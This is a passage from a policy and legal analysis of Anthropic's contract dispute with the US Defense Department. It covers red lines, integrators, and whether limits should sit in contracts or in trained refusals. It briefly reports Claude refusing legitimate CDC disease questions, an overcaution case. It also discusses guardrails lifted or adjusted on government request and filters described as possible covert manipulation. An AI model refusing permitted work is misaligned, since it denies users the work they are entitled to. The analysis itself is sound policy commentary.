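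Google claims the same red lines but gave up more. It accepted a lawful-use term and must adjust its safety settings on request, so its red lines hold only if the government chooses to respect them. Anthropic also relied on the government to respect its limits, but it had kept its bans in the contract. Less is public about xAI. It agreed to lift its guardrails for unclassified work, but it is not clear from that agreement what it would refuse in classified work.

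OpenAI's deal also shows that the department's fears were selective. The department excluded Anthropic because the company might interfere with Claude, although Anthropic had no access to it. It then accepted OpenAI, which can change its filters at will and keeps its model on servers it can reach. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, a filter that blocks a lawful military request might count as manipulation that denies the product's function, so OpenAI's position could depend on the department continuing to trust it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and the ruling gives their employers a commercial reason to worry too.

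### Exceptions, integrators and limits in the model

Anthropic's bargaining position improved when it gave up most of its restrictions and defended only two. It could explain both in a sentence, and Parnell said the department had no wish to cross them. A developer that gives government customers exceptions would do well to keep its own list of forbidden uses short and settle it before the sale.

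A contract should also define its limits. Neither "mass surveillance" nor "lethal autonomous warfare" has an obvious boundary, and Michael could present that vagueness as a demand for case-by-case approval. A contract could say how many people a search may cover without individual suspicion, and which decisions about a strike a person must make. An officer could then apply the rule without calling anyone. The drawback of precise definitions is that they show an agency how to stay just inside them.

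Agreeing in advance on how to end the relationship would also help. Amodei offered to help the department switch suppliers when the two sides were already in dispute. If the contract had required Claude to keep working under the existing terms for, say, six months after termination, the department would have had less reason to fear a sudden withdrawal.

Selling through integrators made the dispute worse. Anthropic did not run the systems that used Claude, so when it wanted to know about a military operation, one of its executives asked a contractor. The department heard about the question and took it as a sign of disloyalty. Michael complained that the use was "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's terms with the main contractor, and he may have been right. A developer in this position needs a named official at the agency who can take such questions, and an agreement that the agency won't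 treat them as a threat to withdraw.

An integrator can also deliver the wrong version. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, perhaps because questions about disease can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode as a reason for distrust, though Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious. A developer that offers a government version should make sure its integrators supply it.

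The exclusion also affects integrators. A contractor that has built Claude into a product for the military has to remove it, and may not want to maintain a separate version for other customers. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Integrators now have a reason to prefer a developer with fewer limits, even if their own customers would never cross those limits.

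The hardest choice is whether to put a limit in the contract or in the model. Anthropic's two bans were only contractual promises, which Anthropic could not enforce and the department could break without Anthropic knowing. A refusal trained into Claude would have worked inside a classified network without Anthropic's help. But the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's power to shape Claude through training as part of the risk, so a developer that moves its limits from the contract into the model may strengthen the case for excluding it.

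Disclosure could reduce that danger. Lin's ruling depended on the difference between an open restriction and covert sabotage, and Henderson made the same distinction. A developer could tell the agency which requests a model will refuse, let it test those refusals before deployment, and promise notice before a new version adds others. The government's purchasing clause for civilian agencies already requires notice when a contractor weakens a model's guardrails. The D.C. majority might still call an announced refusal a manipulation, since it held that motive does not matter. But the department would know what it was buying, and would lose its best argument against a supplier that sets limits.

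A developer's ability to hold out also depends on how much the government wants its product. In April 2026, while the department was defending the ban in court, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying it. White House officials discussed working with the company on the model. A weaker developer that refused the same term would probably have lost its government business, and no one in Washington would have tried to restore it.
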